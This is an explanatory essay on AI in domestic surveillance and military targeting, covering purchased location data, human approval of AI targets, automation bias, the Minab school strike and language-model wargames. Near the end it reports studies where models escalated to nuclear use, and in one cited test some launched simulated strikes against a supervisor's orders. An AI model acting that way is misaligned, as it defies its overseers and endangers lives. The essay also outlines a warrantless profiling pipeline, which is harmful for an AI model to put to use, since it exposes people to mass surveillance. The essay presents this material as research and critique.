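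The US Posse Comitatus Act was written to restrain soldiers in the street, and it is hard to apply to software. Courts usually ask whether soldiers took a direct part in enforcement, for instance by searching or arresting people. Another statute lets the armed forces give police any relevant information collected in normal operations. Suppose a military unit used AI to analyse such information and sent a list of suspects to the police, who made the arrests. No soldier would have searched or arrested anyone, and it is uncertain whether a court would find a violation. If ICE ran the same program, the Act would not apply, because ICE is a civilian agency.

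Military intelligence units have stricter rules, which grew out of the Army surveillance scandal of the 1970s. Executive Order 12333 and a Pentagon manual, DoDM 5240.01, allow them to collect information about Americans only for an authorised mission and only in listed categories, such as counterintelligence. They may not collect it solely to monitor speech or protest that the Constitution protects. However, one category is publicly available information, which the manual defines to include anything the public can buy.

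The Fourth Amendment protects people against unreasonable searches, and police generally need a warrant to search a home or tap a phone. For decades the Supreme Court held that people lose this protection for records they hand to a company, such as a bank. It made an exception in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), which concerned a robbery suspect whose phone company had given the FBI 127 days of location records. The Court held that the FBI needed a warrant because such records reveal so much about a person's life. But the FBI had compelled the company to hand over the records, and the Court did not decide whether the government needs a warrant when a company is willing to sell them.

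### From a phone to a profile without a warrant

Government lawyers have taken the view that a purchase is not a search. In January 2021 the Defense Intelligence Agency told Senator Ron Wyden's office that it bought phone location data and did not think *Carpenter* required a warrant. It kept the American records separate, and its staff had received permission to search them five times in two and a half years. An agency that wanted a profile of a particular person, or of everyone in a city, could proceed like this:

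1. It buys location records from a data broker. Weather apps, games and advertising networks collect them from phones, and each record gives a time, a position and an advertising number instead of a name. A phone that reports every five minutes produces about 105,000 records a year.
2. Software finds where each phone spends the night and where it spends working hours, which usually gives a home and a workplace.
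3. The agency matches the home address with property records, voter rolls or a marketing database. The phone now has a name. Anonymity is weak even without an address: de Montjoye and colleagues found in 2013 that four approximate places and times were enough to single out 95% of people in a dataset of 1.5 million.
4. Software compares the phone's other stops with a map and labels them as a mosque, a clinic, a gun shop or a protest.
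5. It looks for phones that are often in the same place at the same time, and so produces a list of probable friends, lovers and colleagues.
6. A language model combines all this with the person's public posts and writes a summary. A scoring program can then rank the summaries by whatever the agency regards as a threat.

An analyst could do most of this by hand for one person in a few days. For a city of a million phones, the first step alone yields about 105 billion records a year, far too many for people to read. AI makes the work feasible at that scale by interpreting the records at the fourth and sixth steps, which people used to have to do. It also adds errors. For example, it may infer that a man who parks beside a mosque every Friday is worshipping there when he is visiting the dentist next door.

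An agency that buys people's data never has to tell a judge whom it suspects. It can buy data on everybody, whereas even Section 702 requires it to start with a foreigner abroad. In 2024 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have required agencies to get a court order before buying such data, but the Senate did not take it up. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, cited this gap in the law in 2026 when it refused to let the Pentagon use them for mass surveillance of Americans.

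Each step is well documented, and in 2025 ICE signed up for a commercial tool that tracks phones using purchased data. It is not publicly known whether any American agency has run the whole sequence on an entire city.

### Which uses begin with a suspect

A government that refused to use AI at home would leave its people less safe. Attackers often live in the country they attack, as did the man who drove a truck into a crowd in New Orleans on 1 January 2025 and killed 14 people. Foreign agents work there too. Chinese state hackers known as Volt Typhoon used hundreds of infected home and office routers in the United States to hide while they broke into infrastructure networks. The FBI eliminated this threat on American soil by deleting the malware from the routers with a court's permission. It announced the operation in January 2024, and hardly anyone objected.

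One way to separate such cases from Xinjiang is to require individual suspicion. Before the state examines someone's private life, it should have a specific fact that connects that person, or a particular device, with a crime or a foreign power.

| Use of AI | Fact that comes first | Meets the test? |
|---|---|---|
| Analysing the calls of a man seen handing papers to a foreign spy | The meeting | Yes |
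| Finding infected routers and cleaning them under a warrant | The malware | Yes |
| Finding the address of someone whom a judge has ordered deported | The order | Yes, but not for others at the address |
| Listing the phones present at two bombings | A crime, but no suspect yet | Only for phones at both sites |
| Scanning a passer-by's face to check immigration status | Usually none | Usually not |
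| Profiling everyone who attended a protest | None | No |
| Flagging homes that use a lot of electricity | None | No |

The test would have allowed more than its critics might expect, and software that joined the CIA's and FBI's records on two of the September 2001 hijackers would have met it easily. Before the attacks, the CIA knew that both men had links to al-Qaeda and that at least one had a US visa, but it did not tell the FBI in time.

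The test would also miss some attackers. Someone who plans alone and tells nobody may give the police no specific fact until he acts, and the New Orleans attacker may have been such a person. Supporters of wider searches can fairly say that using the test means accepting these deaths. But a search of everyone might well miss the same man, and it would flag far more innocent people than attackers.

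Societies accept some searches of people who are not suspected of anything, such as airport screening. Airport staff treat every passenger alike, look for weapons and let people go within minutes. A location profile, by contrast, covers years of a person's movements, and that person never learns of it.

The test fails if an agency can treat the AI's own output as the specific fact. Police in Xinjiang did this when they detained people because the platform had listed them. A flag that is right one time in a hundred might justify a second look at records the state already lawfully holds, but it could not justify a search of somebody's home. A judge who saw only a high score could not tell how often such scores are right.

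## Whether human approval keeps people in charge

Human approval is the step at which a person accepts or rejects what a system proposes. An officer approving a target can be in much the same position as a judge who sees only a high score. Approval makes somebody formally responsible for each strike, but that person is in charge only if they could realistically notice and stop a mistake.

### What judgment requires

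Suppose a system proposes 1,000 targets, of which 100 are wrong. An officer who approves them all has made 1,000 formal decisions and prevented no mistakes. To do better, the officer needs four things:

1. Time to examine the evidence behind a proposal, and not just the proposal.
2. Independent information, meaning evidence that comes neither from the system nor from the data it used.
3. Competence, which includes knowing where the system tends to fail as well as knowing the law and the place.
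4. Freedom to say no without penalty. An officer with a daily quota of targets doesn't have it.

Human reviewers need time, expertise, good evidence and the freedom to refuse, and having more of one doesn't make up for lacking another. An officer with a whole day to review a strike on a clinic will still approve it if the only file on the building describes it as a barracks. An expert with excellent evidence is of little use if the commander replaces anyone who rejects too many targets.

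Most of these conditions were missing in the accounts of Lavender. One Israeli officer told +972 Magazine that he spent about 20 seconds on each target and had "zero added-value as a human". The magazine's sources said the main check was whether the target was a man. At 20 seconds each, one officer could get through all 37,000 names in about five working weeks, whereas an hour on each would take about 18 years. Sources also said superiors pressed for more targets, so it is doubtful that officers could freely say no.

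The Israeli army disputes this account, and so do some researchers. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) cite a later Washington Post investigation and think the reports that operators had only seconds were probably wrong. They attribute how the army used Lavender to the confidence level commanders were willing to accept. If they are right, the commanders who set that level made the most important decision, and the officers who approved individual names had less influence than their signatures suggest.

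A Maven operator told Bloomberg in 2024 that he could sign off on as many as 80 targets an hour with the software, compared with 30 without it. That is 45 seconds for each target instead of two minutes, although signing off on a target is not the same as ordering a strike. Press accounts also describe four clicks between identifying a target and striking it, but this is weaker evidence of hasty decisions, because a commander can think for an hour between clicks.

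Maven also reduces the number of people involved in targeting. According to Kahn and colleagues, the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used it with 20 staff to match the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had needed more than 2,000. That leaves about a hundredth as many people with a chance to notice that a proposed target is a school.

### Why people trust a machine too much

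Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should have raised doubt. It leads to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person follows bad advice, for example by firing at a friendly aircraft that the software has labelled hostile. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the machine raised no alarm.

Patriot crews made errors of commission in the 2003 Iraq war. One battery shot down a British Tornado jet, killing both crew members, after its software classified the plane as a missile. Ten days later another battery shot down a US Navy fighter and killed its pilot. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found that the army had trained its crews to trust the software. Kahn and colleagues would blame such a case largely on the procedure, because soldiers who trust a machine because they were told to are not necessarily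 biased.

People can also trust a machine too little, which researchers call algorithm aversion. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected its output.

Automation bias tends to get worse as machines get better. In a 2016 review, David Lyell and Enrico Coiera reported that people made more errors of this kind when automation was always highly accurate than when its accuracy varied. This is because it is hard to stay alert for rare mistakes. An officer who reviews 50 proposals a day will see a wrong one about every two days if the system is right 99% of the time, but only about every 20 days if it is right 99.9% of the time.

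A more accurate machine can still be the better choice even if officers catch fewer of its mistakes. Out of 1,000 proposals, a system that is right 90% of the time makes 100 mistakes, and an alert officer who catches half of them leaves 50. A system that is right 99% of the time leaves 10 even if the officer catches none.

The danger is that an officer may keep trusting the machine after its accuracy falls. If an officer learned to trust the imaginary detector in the war zone and kept approving its flags at home, about 99% of those approvals would be wrong.

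Fear of blame can also push officers towards approval. An officer who rejects a genuine rocket launcher as a target may have to answer for the soldiers it later kills, whereas one who approves a wrong target can say the system recommended it. But Kahn and colleagues cite research showing that people generally blame harmful actions more than harmful inaction, which should make it easier to refuse. Which effect is stronger probably depends on how commanders treat officers who refuse.

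### What the experiments found

In 2022 Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested 9,000 adults for automation bias in nine countries: the United States, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden, the United Kingdom, China and Russia. They published the results in 2024 as *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*. Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and used the taper of the wing and the shapes of the wingtip and tail to decide whether each aircraft belonged to their own country or an adversary.

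After five practice rounds with feedback, each participant did ten rounds with a time limit of 7 or 10 seconds and part of the aircraft hidden. The participant gave an answer, received advice and could then change the answer. Horowitz and Kahn randomly varied whether the advice was right, whether it came from an AI or a human analyst, and whether they described the adviser as thoroughly tested or still in testing. In some rounds, participants received no advice.

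Participants were more likely to switch their answer when the adviser was described as well tested. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice, while those with a little experience relied on it too much. This excess trust levelled off among those with the most experience. A little training might therefore be worse than none. However, only 25 of the 9,000 participants answered both factual questions about AI correctly, so the study included few experts.

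Kahn and colleagues ran the same experiment in May 2025 on cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. Of the 529 cadets they invited, 236 took part. They compared these cadets with the 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had been to university.

The cadets did much better than the public. In the easier rounds with AI advice, they switched to a wrong answer on that advice 3.9% of the time, compared with 9.0% for the public. These percentages are of all such rounds, including those in which the advice was right. When the advice was wrong, a cadet had an estimated 8.3% chance of following it and a member of the public 18.2%, after adjusting for age, sex, background in AI, trust in AI and skill in the practice rounds.

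The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing, and it made little difference whether the adviser was an AI or a person. The public group hardly distinguished between the two levels of testing. Cadets were more enthusiastic about AI's benefits than the public, but also more likely to worry about its dangers and less likely to think it more accurate than people.

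Kahn and colleagues report what they describe as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. Future officers showed less than half as much of this bias as civilians of the same age. Over-trust in computers is therefore not a fixed human trait, which is a serious problem for the view that soldiers will simply do what the computer recommends.

The experiment can't show that military training caused the difference between the cadets and the public, because the cadets weren't assigned to West Point at random. The cadets also got 77% of the practice rounds right, compared with 52% for the public, which is hardly better than guessing. The two surveys were three years apart, and many people became used to AI tools in that time. No participant was tired, under fire or responsible for a real death.

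Cadets were no better than the public at accepting good advice. Both groups failed to switch to the AI's correct answer in about 45% of the easier rounds. However, this measure can't separate distrust of the AI from confidence in their own first answer.

In the easier rounds, the cadets could also check the AI's advice against the picture in front of them, and nobody punished them for rejecting it. A targeting officer may not have those advantages. Kahn and colleagues left the harder rounds out of this analysis because one of the three features was completely hidden, so participants could not verify the advice. An officer who sees only the system's own file on a target is closer to the position of participants in those harder rounds. The cadets' results suggest that trained people with independent evidence can be a good check on the AI, even when they have to work quickly, but they don't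 show how well the same people would do without that evidence.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, US missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. The strike killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Most of what is known about how it happened comes from officials who described an unpublished Pentagon investigation to Bloomberg.

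The school stood on land that was once part of a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. Walls and separate entrances had since cut it off from the compound, and satellite images showed a playground and sports markings. An analyst reportedly noticed some of the changes as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* explains that the database kept listing the site as military.

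The officials also said that some staff at US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, had relied too heavily on AI. These staff had expected Maven in particular to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. If the officials are right, the staff made an error of omission, which the West Point experiment could not test.

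AI was therefore part of the process that led to the strike, and investigators reportedly listed over-reliance on it among the causes. But no public evidence shows that an AI chose the school, or that the strike would not have happened without AI. The wrong label dated from years before the war, and planners working entirely by hand from the same database would have found it too.

Something similar happened without modern AI in 1999, when an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people because the CIA had mistaken the building for a Yugoslav military supply office. The databases used to check for such mistakes did not have the embassy's current address. One intelligence officer doubted the target and tried to raise the alarm, but the strike went ahead.

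AI may also have contributed to the Minab strike less directly, by making a faster campaign possible. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The officials told Bloomberg that the administration's order for an overwhelming assault had shortened the time for finalising targets, and that cuts to civilian-protection staff had also played a part. When software prepares more targets, people can give each one less attention unless commanders add staff to check them. However, political leaders ordered the pace, and nobody has published how long anyone spent on this target.

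Independent information was the most clearly unmet of the four conditions for judgment. The evidence existed but did not reach the people who needed it. An experienced officer with plenty of time and complete freedom to refuse might still have approved the strike after reading that file.

The Pentagon opened its investigation in March and had published no results by July. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* cites a CNN report that the Pentagon had delayed an intelligence review tied to the strike. The Straits Times reported that in October advisers to Hegseth planned to hold back the investigation's report until after the November midterm elections at the earliest. Officials said the investigation had been almost complete for months, but the Pentagon's formal position was that it was continuing. The Pentagon does not appear to have released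 a public version by early December.

A UN-backed fact-finding mission has separately found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was an indiscriminate attack and a war crime. That judgment concerns the attack as a whole and would not depend on whether software or a person made the original mistake.

On 16 September 2026, witnesses told a congressional hearing that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions. Critics at the hearing warned that AI targeting may move faster than people can authenticate the targets (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The known facts about Minab only partly support this warning. More time would have helped if somebody had used it to look at recent images or find the analyst's observations from 2019, but not if they had spent it on the same database.

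### The Pentagon's rule on human judgment

The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, is the main American rule on weapons that can choose their own targets. Ashton Carter, then the deputy defence secretary, issued it in November 2012, and the Pentagon updated it in January 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). Its original aim was to "minimize the probability and consequences of failures" that could lead to unintended attacks, as the Federation of American Scientists quoted it at the time.

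The directive requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not define "appropriate". American diplomats have explained at UN talks that the right level depends on the weapon and the situation, and that judgment need not mean manual control of each shot. This is reasonable, since a gun that protects a ship from missiles needs different supervision from a drone that attacks people. But it also means almost nobody can prove a breach. For example, the directive gives no way to tell whether an officer who approves targets at 20 seconds each is exercising enough judgment.

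The rest of the directive is more specific. It requires realistic testing, and senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before development and again before use. The deputy defence secretary can waive the review when there is an urgent military need. The directive exempts some operator-supervised defences from the review, such as those that protect bases and ships from sudden or massed attacks.

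The directive applies to weapons, so software that only proposes targets for people to approve largely falls outside it. It also excludes cyber capabilities. Maven could therefore propose targets for thousands of strikes without the review that a new autonomous missile would need. A program that listed citizens for arrest would not need that review either, because it would not count as a weapon.

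President Trump ordered a rewrite of the directive on 5 June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the defence secretary 90 days, until 3 September, to update it and called for annual reviews after that. The update was meant to ensure that AI systems respect the chain of command, and the memorandum kept commanders accountable for protecting Americans' privacy and civil liberties. The order to update the directive did not require a definition of appropriate human judgment.

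No updated text or announcement of one appears to have become public by early December. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline, or it may have issued the update without publishing it. The latest version outsiders can check is from 2023, so they can't tell what has changed. A Pentagon memo of 30 November set dates for preparing the Autonomous Warfare Command, including 7 January for nominating its commander. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) does not list the directive among the milestones.

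In April the Pentagon revised its doctrine on how US forces choose targets, and the public learned of the changes only after Bloomberg obtained the document. The doctrine describes current practice as having a human "in the loop" who initiates each action. It envisions future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The Pentagon responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that its AI does not select or strike targets autonomously.

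Moving from approval to monitoring would make an officer's inaction much more dangerous. A strike that needs approval doesn't happen if a tired or distracted officer does nothing, but a monitored strike goes ahead unless the officer intervenes in time. Errors of omission then become the main danger, and the evidence that cadets resist bad advice doesn't cover them.

International rules are unlikely to fill the gap soon. A draft in the UN negotiations on autonomous weapons required a person to verify a target identified by AI before a strike, but the United States and Russia had this requirement removed in 2026, according to UNN's *The United States and Russia have relaxed rules for combat AI*, which relayed a Washington Post report. The US Senate's draft defence bill would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law for planning attacks, but NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy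 Is Up For Debate* notes that the bill doesn't explain what this judgment would look like.

### When the machine should decide

People who favour more delegation can argue that human judgment has a poor record in war. Frightened or angry soldiers kill civilians whom a calmer person would have spared. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued for years that a robot could behave better, partly because it could hold its fire when a soldier would shoot in self-defence. On Kahn and colleagues' account of the Vincennes, 290 people might have lived if the crew had believed the computer.

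AI might also have saved the children in Minab. A program that compared recent satellite images with the targeting database could have detected a playground at a supposed military site. A source told Bloomberg that, since the attack, Palantir has built tools to recheck the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies human reviewers may have missed.

A rough calculation shows why this use is promising. If 5 out of 1,000 planned targets rest on outdated intelligence, a checking program that flags 90% of those and 5% of the rest would flag about 54 targets, including four or five of the bad ones. Analysts could examine 54 targets far more carefully than 1,000. Most of the flags would be false alarms, as in a search for plotters, but here a false alarm would take up a few hours of work and perhaps delay a strike, without depriving anyone of their liberty.

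A program like this can stop a strike but can't start one, so a government could give it considerable freedom without giving it the power to kill. It would still do harm if planners assumed that every target it hadn't flagged was safe to strike, which is close to what some staff reportedly assumed about Maven. The program has to add to the ordinary checks, but a commander in a hurry will be tempted to let it replace them. No public study appears to have measured whether military AI has reduced civilian deaths overall, so the argument rests mostly on what such tools could do.

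The argument that human approval is too slow is stronger, but it applies to fewer decisions. A missile that flies just above the sea may come over a ship's horizon about 25 kilometres away. At 300 metres per second it arrives in about 83 seconds, and at 900 metres per second in about 28. If five of the slower missiles came together, an officer who took 20 seconds to approve each shot would run out of time before approving the fifth. The commander has to decide beforehand where and when to switch on the automatic defence. The Patriot deaths show that such defences sometimes kill the wrong people, but a ship without one could lose its whole crew.

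The April doctrine goes further and suggests that the speed of future warfare "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". Whether speed really requires this depends on the decision:

| Decision | Time usually available | Does speed justify acting without approval? |
|---|---|---|
| Shooting down a missile on its way to a ship | Seconds | Yes, within an area and period that a commander has set |
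| Disconnecting an infected computer from a network | Seconds to minutes | Usually, because staff can reconnect it |
| Striking a rocket launcher that may soon move | Minutes | Rarely, if someone with recent images is on duty |
| Striking a building on a prepared list | Days to years | No |
| Detaining or killing someone because of a risk score | Usually days or more | No |

The school in Minab belongs in the fourth row. It could not move, and analysts had years to check what it was. Surprise makes the first day of a war unusually valuable, so there can be good military reasons to hit many targets at once. But planners can check a list of buildings before the war begins, and if they don't have enough people to check them all, they can strike fewer.

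Few decisions about a country's own people are as urgent as shooting down a missile. Police sometimes have seconds to stop a gunman, but they are reacting to something they can see. A person whom software has flagged as a possible future attacker can usually still be found the next day, so there is time for a detective to visit and a judge to consider evidence beyond the software's score.

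## How AI could escalate a conflict abroad

A defence system that never turned on its own citizens could still get them killed by starting a war or making a small one much larger. The chance that an enemy attacks, *p*, depends partly on what the system does, but the formula for total risk leaves out this danger because it treats *p* as a fact about the enemy alone. If the system moves missiles towards a border or disables a rival's radars, the rival has more reason to attack, and any retaliation falls on the country the system was supposed to protect.

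### Striking first because waiting looks riskier

Suppose a system estimates a loss of 100 units if the enemy strikes first and 40 if the system itself strikes first, because the enemy would fire its surviving missiles. If neither side attacks, the loss is zero. The expected loss from waiting is 100 × *q*, where *q* is the chance that the enemy is about to strike, so attacking has the lower expected loss whenever *q* is above 40%. At 30%, the system waits. If enemy troops then leave their barracks and the estimate rises to 50%, it attacks, although the troops may have moved only because they feared an attack.

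In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling described how two sides that both prefer peace can end up at war because each expects the other to attack out of fear.

AI could also lower the 40% threshold. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) discusses the worry that AI might locate an enemy's submarines and mobile launchers, or make missile defence much more effective. If striking first then meant losing only 20 units, a 20% chance of an enemy attack would be enough to justify it. The political scientist James Fearon, whom the paper cites, thinks countermeasures could defeat such methods even if the AI were superintelligent. But even if he is right, a rival that fears losing its missiles has a reason to fire them early.

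Striking first sometimes works, as it did in June 1967, when Israel destroyed most of Egypt's air force on the ground within hours. In October 1962, American military chiefs pressed President John F. Kennedy to bomb the Soviet missile sites in Cuba, but he chose a naval blockade instead. American intelligence agencies did not know that the Soviet forces there already had nuclear warheads for battlefield use. An AI system working from the same intelligence would have greatly underestimated the danger of striking first.

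### Reacting faster than leaders can talk

Two automated systems can escalate a conflict even if neither predicts a war. Suppose each answers the other's last move with one that is 10% more forceful, a rule that might seem moderate. The force would double about every seven moves. The two governments would have about a week to notice and talk before it doubled if each move took a day, but only about seven minutes if each move took a minute.

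On 6 May 2010, automated trading programs on the American stock market reacted to one another's sales, and share prices that were already falling dropped by roughly another 5% within minutes. An exchange's safety mechanism then paused trading in an important futures contract for five seconds, and prices began to recover. The exchange could do this because it ran the market, but nobody has that authority over two opposing armed forces whose AI systems react to each other in a similar way.

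Kempkey and colleagues argue that the great powers avoided war with each other during the Cold War partly because they had hours to make decisions, could communicate directly and recognised each other's nuclear red lines. Even so, they sometimes avoided war only narrowly. Kempkey and colleagues expect AI to leave less time for decisions, and fabricated images and messages to make it harder for governments to trust the information they receive in a crisis.

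Faster software could also give leaders more time. If a program analysed radar data in ten seconds instead of five minutes, a president would have almost five more minutes to think or call the other side. This benefit disappears if the armed forces use the saved time to respond sooner, as a government that fears a first strike will be tempted to do.

### Mistaking a false alarm for an attack

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was monitoring the Soviet Union's new early-warning satellites from a bunker near Moscow. The computer reported that the United States had launched one missile, and then four more. It gave the alarm its highest reliability rating.

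Petrov told his superiors that the alarm was a malfunction. He reasoned that a real American attack would begin with hundreds of missiles, not five. He also didn't fully trust the satellite system, which was new, and ground radar had not confirmed the launches. Sunlight reflected from high clouds had triggered the satellite alarm.

Petrov could not have launched a missile himself, and his superiors might have waited for radar confirmation whatever he told them, so nobody knows how close the world came to war. But Soviet leaders feared an American first strike at the time, and Soviet fighters had shot down a South Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier, killing 269 people. Petrov later admitted he had been far from certain.

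Modern software that combined satellite and radar data might well have rejected this alarm too, and it could have been more reliable than a tired officer. A false alarm with a cause the software's designers never thought of would be harder to reject, because that would require doubting the machine itself, as Petrov did.

Even a system that calculates correctly can be dangerous. Suppose it detects every real attack but also raises a false alarm on one day in 1,000. If the chance of a surprise attack on an ordinary day is one in a million, only about one alarm in 1,000 is real. If a crisis raises the daily chance of attack to one in 1,000, about half the alarms are real. The system could therefore ignore an alarm in normal times but retaliate after an identical one during a crisis. About half of those retaliations would be responses to false alarms, and the system would be starting the war.

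Fearing a first strike, the Soviet Union built Perimeter, a partly automated system known in the West as the "dead hand", which was meant to send launch orders if an American attack had killed the leadership. Its defenders argued that it made war less likely, because leaders who were sure of retaliation could wait when a warning was doubtful. This is a serious argument for automation, but it holds only if the system never registers a nuclear attack that hasn't happened. Rendall and colleagues treat Perimeter as a precedent for automated launch decisions, which they think might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground.

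### Language models as heads of government

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) tested how language models handle international crises by having them play governments. In each run, one model controlled eight imaginary nations for 14 simulated days. Each day it chose each nation's actions from a list of 27, from trade talks to nuclear attack. The researchers tested five models in three scenarios, with ten runs of each combination, or 150 runs in all.

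"Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making" scored each action in its simulations by severity, from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for a nuclear strike, so a single strike outweighed 29 de-escalating actions. Even in the scenario that began without a conflict, GPT-3.5's average score rose from about 10 to 26. All five language models tested built up their forces, and none showed a statistically significant de-escalation over the 14 simulated days. GPT-3.5 once used first-strike reasoning to justify a full nuclear attack on a neighbour, saying it would "neutralize their nuclear threat".

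Nuclear attacks were rare, however. They made up about 0.2% of the actions GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat took in the peaceful scenario, and GPT-4 and Claude 2 never launched one. For GPT-4-Base, which had no safety training, the figure was about 7%. These models are now outdated, but the gap suggests that safety training makes a large difference.

In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Lamparth, Corso and colleagues gave more than a hundred national-security experts a fictional crisis between the United States and China, without nuclear options, and had language models simulate the experts' teams. The models and the experts agreed on about half of the 21 possible actions. They differed systematically on the rest, and the models could be more aggressive than the experts. How aggressive the models were depended partly on whether the researchers asked them to simulate the team's discussion or just give its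 decisions. The models also behaved much the same when the researchers described the players as pacifists or as "aggressive sociopaths", so they were a poor substitute for people who disagree.

The most alarming results come from *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026). Kenneth Payne, of King's College London, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers loosely modelled on the United States and the Soviet Union. The models played 21 games, with 329 turns in total. On each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which didn't have to match what they had announced. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

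In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. After a nuclear threat or attack, the opponent de-escalated only 25% of the time.

The simulations ended in all-out nuclear war three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a lower level of escalation, and a rule that simulated accidents raised it to the highest. In one of these, the model had described its attack as "strictly limited" to military targets. Only the side that had the accident was told about it, so the attack looked deliberate to its opponent, and there was no human like Petrov to question it.

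### Why one model gives such different answers

Payne's games strongly encouraged escalation. The side that took the more forceful action gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. Nuclear war wore down a side's forces, but civilian deaths did not affect the score. In one scenario the models were told that whoever struck first "will likely survive and dominate", and in another that "all options must be considered" because losing meant the end of the country. This makes it less surprising that the models never made concessions.

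The rules don't fully explain the models' behaviour, though. When GPT-5.2 played against itself in a game about alliances, neither side used a nuclear weapon in 40 turns. Payne found that the models kept their distinctive styles whichever country they played. But 21 games are too few to estimate rates precisely, as he acknowledges. The games with deadlines also had different plots, so he could not fully separate the effects of time pressure and plot.

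Two papers from August 2026 tested newer models in other ways, and both included GPT-5.2. In one, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) gave eight models written scenarios and a fixed list of answers. The models answered every prompt five times, for about 380,000 answers in all. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, every model chose to use nuclear weapons less than 2% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. The models chose to threaten nuclear use in 8% to 22% of answers, depending on the model.

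In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026), nine models advised a country on the last move of a board game. Launching a nuclear weapon guaranteed victory, the enemy could not retaliate, and the prompt did not mention civilians. Each model played 30 times in each combination of three situations and four languages.

| Test of GPT-5.2 | How often it used nuclear weapons |
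|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues: choose from a list of answers | Under 2% of answers |
| Payne: games without a set deadline | 17% of games |
| Payne: games with a deadline | 100% of games |
| Touchent: last move of a board game, in English | 100% of runs |

Some of the gap arises because a model has many chances to use a weapon in a game and only one in a written question. But Payne's games averaged 16 turns, and at that length even a model that used a weapon on 2% of turns would use one in only about 28% of games. His three models used one in 64% to 86% of theirs. Most of the gap probably comes from the rules, the stories and the way each crisis built up.

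Small changes in wording also affected the results. When winning was already certain, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of Touchent's English runs and in none of the Japanese ones. Telling it to do all its reasoning in English raised the English rate to 93%. Touchent presented the decision as a move in a game because several models refused to answer when he asked them directly about nuclear use. The models may have been acting out a familiar kind of story, and nobody knows whether they would do the same if they had reason to think the missiles were real.

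Better instructions might reduce the danger, but a government could not assume that AI models would always follow them. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) reports that two simple, non-technical changes substantially reduced escalation in an earlier wargame, and argues that calls to restrict such models in national security are premature. However, in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), Fujimoto and Benz cite a 2025 test of 12 models in which some launched simulated nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders. They add that stronger reasoning did not remove the problem.

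### Advice in a crisis

No government has said it would let a language model command its forces, and Payne writes that nobody proposes letting one make nuclear decisions. The games are therefore poor evidence of how a war would start. They are more useful as a warning about the advice models give, because armed forces already use them to draft plans and compare options.

An adviser should at least give the same answer to the same question. In the tests by Jensen and colleagues, a model gave the same answer all five times for only 43% of the escalation prompts. For 24% of them, it recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and something milder in others. A staff officer who asked once would see only one answer and might assume the model always gives it, especially since people tend to trust machines too much. But consistency doesn't prove good judgment. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most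 consistent model on these prompts and also chose nuclear use most often.

The answers also depended on which country the model was advising. On average, the models chose a nuclear threat or strike 31% of the time when they advised North Korea and 10% when they advised the United States. Jensen and colleagues caution that the difference may not be bias, since countries have different nuclear doctrines. But if planners use a model to predict what an enemy will do, and it overestimates the enemy's readiness to use nuclear weapons, their estimate of *q* will be too high and striking first will look wiser than it is.

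Testing an AI only without time pressure could miss its worst advice. GPT-5.2 was mostly restrained in Payne's open-ended games but used nuclear weapons in every game with a deadline. A ministry that ran only open-ended tests might conclude that the model was a cautious adviser and rely on it in a crisis, when leaders often face deadlines.

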